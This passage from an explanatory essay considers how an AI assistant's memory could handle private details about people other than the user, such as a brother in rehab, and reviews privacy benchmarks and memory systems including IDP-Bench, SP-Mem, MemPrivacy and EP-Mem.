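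A vaguer label such as "Leo, private, check with Maya" is safer to store, but it gives the assistant less information. If Maya asks for a message to Leo's mother about Saturday's barbecue, the assistant may mention the man Leo is bringing because the label doesn't specify what to leave out.

The assistant's behaviour can reveal a label too. If Maya's mother asks about the family and the assistant answers questions about everyone except Dan, she may well wonder what is wrong with him.

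### Choosing when to forget

An expiry date suits details about a temporary crisis. The assistant could delete the detail about Dan's rehab after the party, so he wouldn't have to hope Maya remembers to do it. For Ruth, the day after the hearing seems like a natural deadline, although courts sometimes postpone hearings.

There is no obvious date to delete the note about Nina. A note deleted after a month would already be gone if she stopped answering messages in the sixth week. For Leo, even a week may be too long, since one careless email to his parents in that time could out him.

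The assistant could instead renew a note whenever the user brings up the subject. The note about the father's diagnosis would stay for as long as his son kept asking about it, while the one about Dan's rehab would expire once Maya stopped mentioning it. If she talked about her worries for him every week, the note would stay, but she would probably still need it.

### Asking Maya first

If the assistant asked only before saving notes about other people, it would ask fairly rarely, whereas asking about every note would soon become annoying. In Garimella's sample of ChatGPT users, people with saved memories had about 16 each, and on average fewer than one of those identified somebody else. Newer kinds of memory gather more, so the number of notes about other people would probably be higher now.

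The assistant should word the question to remind Maya whose information it is. "Remember that your brother is in rehab?" encourages a quick yes. A better version is "Dan may not want this kept. Save only that the party is alcohol-free?", which also offers her something almost as useful. If a user has just read a suicidal message from a friend, the assistant should wait until the conversation has moved on before asking, because nobody should have to deal with a pop-up about memory settings at that moment.

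People seem to want to be asked. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students and young professionals, about ChatGPT's memory. Some wanted to decide what it added, or to accept a change before it replaced an old entry. Others asked for timed deletion, memories sorted into categories, and a way to see which memory had affected an answer. They also wanted to know what the system had inferred about them and to be able to delete it.

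These wishes don't all support the same rule. One participant thought users should edit memories themselves, with no need for the model to refine them. That would rule out automatic consequence-only notes, which depend on the model rewriting what the user said. Another had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it, so people may not use the controls they are given.

Zhang and colleagues suggest holding each new memory as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. They also warn that more control means more effort, which can leave people too tired to make careful choices. Their interviews were about the participants' own privacy, so they don't show how much effort people would make to protect a brother's privacy.

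One of the wishes could easily be adapted to help Dan. If the assistant sorted memories by person as well as by subject, Maya could open a page about him, see everything the assistant had stored and delete it all at once. She would still be deciding for him, but she would know how much the assistant had stored about him.

### A mixture of rules

A sensible default would probably combine several of these rules. The assistant would keep only the consequence for Dan and nothing for Leo. It would keep Ruth's details in a separate project until the hearing was over. It would remember Nina's message for some weeks and use it only in conversations with Maya. It would ask the carer only once whether to remember his father's diagnosis.

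This would serve all five people better than any single rule, but Maya would find it harder to predict what the assistant will remember. The system would also have to work out whom a message is about, what kind of detail it contains and why the user mentioned it.

### Can models tell who else is involved?

The most direct evidence comes from *IDP-Bench*, published in June 2026. It tested eight open models on 97 invented scenarios involving things like group photos, shared calendars and meeting notes. In each, someone was about to share information that also concerned other people. The models answered nine questions, each in five different wordings. Two of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, graded all the answers, including their own.

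| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the information belonged to several people | Six of eight models scored above 90% |
| Name the other people it concerned | Seven of eight scored below 74% |
| Judge whether sharing it was appropriate | Five of eight scored below 77% |

The high scores for recognising co-ownership are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer was "yes" in every scenario. The correct answer about whether sharing was appropriate was always "no", so a model could get full marks on both questions without reading the scenarios.

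The smallest Qwen model may have defaulted to answering "no". In a smaller check with 17 new scenarios, it scored 0% on co-ownership and 100% on appropriateness, exactly the scores it would get by giving that answer every time.

The researchers checked whether models judged appropriateness better when they had also named the other people correctly. This made almost no difference, and with one of the marking models the average score rose only from 76.9% to 77.3%. It rose by about six points when models had correctly explained, in all five wordings, what the information would reveal about those people. The models' judgments may mostly have reflected a general bias against sharing private information. That is a poor basis for memory rules, because an assistant that always said no would protect Dan but would also forget the father's medicines.

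Naming the other people is a better test because it has no fixed answer. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named them correctly about 80% of the time. Many of the wrong answers were partly right; for example, the model named some of the people but missed others. Missing one person could still matter a lot in a family. If the assistant notices that a message concerns Ruth and her ex but overlooks their son, it may apply the right rule to the adults and still store the child's medical history.

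The models tested were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, so current assistants may do considerably better. But the test covered sharing information, not storing it, and the models only had to answer questions. *IDP-Bench* cites earlier research that found a model's answers about privacy don't reliably predict what the model does during a task.

### Hiding the exact details

Several research teams have built memory systems that apply privacy rules. Two of these systems work mainly by hiding exact details, so they can use a memory without exposing everything in it.

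*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SP-Mem. When it writes a memory, it replaces private details with masked or more general versions and keeps the originals in a separate store. It restores an original only if the task requires it and the user agrees. This combines leaving details out with asking first, but the system asks before using a detail rather than before storing it.

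The researchers tested SP-Mem with 100 invented users and 5,400 requests. When a request needed only the user's preferences, exact private details appeared in 0.33% of answers, compared with 16% when the model could read the user's whole history. When the user had refused permission, such details appeared in just over 1% of answers. Depending on the model, the system recognised between 84% and 92% of the requests that needed permission, and it never asked for permission unnecessarily.

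Those are good results, but they count only exact details. An answer that said "your brother's treatment" without naming the clinic would pass. The system also defines private data as "user-specific information". Its list of 37 types includes diagnoses, addresses and credit scores, but not sexuality or criminal records. Leo's secret isn't on the list. Dan's diagnosis might be, but Maya, rather than Dan, gives permission to use it.

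*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding private details from the company that runs the memory. A small model on the user's device finds these details and replaces each with a placeholder that shows its type, such as "EMAIL_1". The company receives the placeholders instead of the real details, and the device puts the details back into the answer.

The placeholders preserve most of the usefulness of memory. With Mem0, a widely used memory system, a model answered 68.6% of test questions correctly without protection and 67.9% with MemPrivacy. Replacing the private details with asterisks instead reduced accuracy to 26.8%. Across the three memory systems and two sets of questions tested, MemPrivacy lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

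The small model still misses some private details. In tests on conversations generated from invented user profiles, the best version scored 86 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many details it finds with how often it is right. The model's definitions refer to identifying "a natural person", so they could include Dan, but the scores don't show whether it finds a brother's details as reliably as the user's own.

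For Dan, MemPrivacy would help most if someone at the company read Maya's memory, or if a court ordered the company to hand it over. Even then, a placeholder for a diagnosis next to the words "Maya's brother" would reveal that Dan has one. MemPrivacy would not help with the Christmas invitation, because the device restores the real details before Maya sends it.

### Deciding who may hear what

*EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the system closest to the label rule, designed for assistants that talk to other people on a user's behalf. The user assigns each contact a level, from close family to the general public, and decides which kinds of information each level may hear. The system sorts remembered events into these kinds. Only the user may hear about an event that fits none of them, which is a sensible default for unforeseen secrets.

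It can also make exceptions for individuals. Maya's mother might be allowed to hear most family news but not the news about Dan. When she asks the assistant how he is, the system removes the details she shouldn't hear or makes them less specific, then answers from what is left.

To test this, the researchers wrote EP-Bench, which consists of ten invented lives, each covering about seven to 18 months of private chats, group chats and social media posts. The main version contains 752 events. In one task, the model had to list the people who could hear a piece of information. DeepSeek V4 Flash got the list exactly right in 22% of 50 questions when it read the whole story, and in 68% when it used EP-Mem.

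The improvement is probably smaller than those figures suggest. When the researchers marked the model's reasoning instead of its final answer, it still scored 68% with EP-Mem, but 48% without it. Stronger models also improved less with EP-Mem. On half of the questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 64% without it and 68% with it, while Qwen3.6 27B scored 64% either way. Their scores rose to 80% and 88% after another AI system revised EP-Mem's instructions in response to its mistakes.

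The effect on actual answers was clearer. When DeepSeek V4 Flash was given only the relevant conversations and a simple instruction, 73.8% of its answers revealed something the listener shouldn't have heard. EP-Mem reduced this to 18%, and the revised instructions reduced it to 13.6%. Even 13.6% would be far too high if Dan's mother asked about him every week.

A much simpler rule, letting the model use only conversations the listener had taken part in, also worked fairly well. It cut the figure to 47.7%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a smaller set of questions, the figure was 7.4%, slightly lower than the 11.1% for EP-Mem with revised instructions. The rule is easy for users to understand, because the assistant tells people only about conversations they were part of. Dan's mother wasn't part of his call to Maya, so the assistant couldn't use it to answer her.

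Sun and colleagues use Petronio's theory to argue that only the user can define these relationships and permissions. But in that theory, Maya only co-owns Dan's secret. Under EP-Mem, she could let all close family hear about health, and the system would treat Dan's relapse as hers to share.

EP-Mem can take Dan's wishes into account only when a conversation contains an explicit request for secrecy. It is then supposed to add the people who mustn't know to a list of exceptions that overrides the general permissions. If Dan texts "Don't tell Mum" and the assistant can read Maya's messages, it could follow his instruction without Maya doing anything. But Dan rang her from the clinic, so the assistant would know about his request only if she mentioned it.
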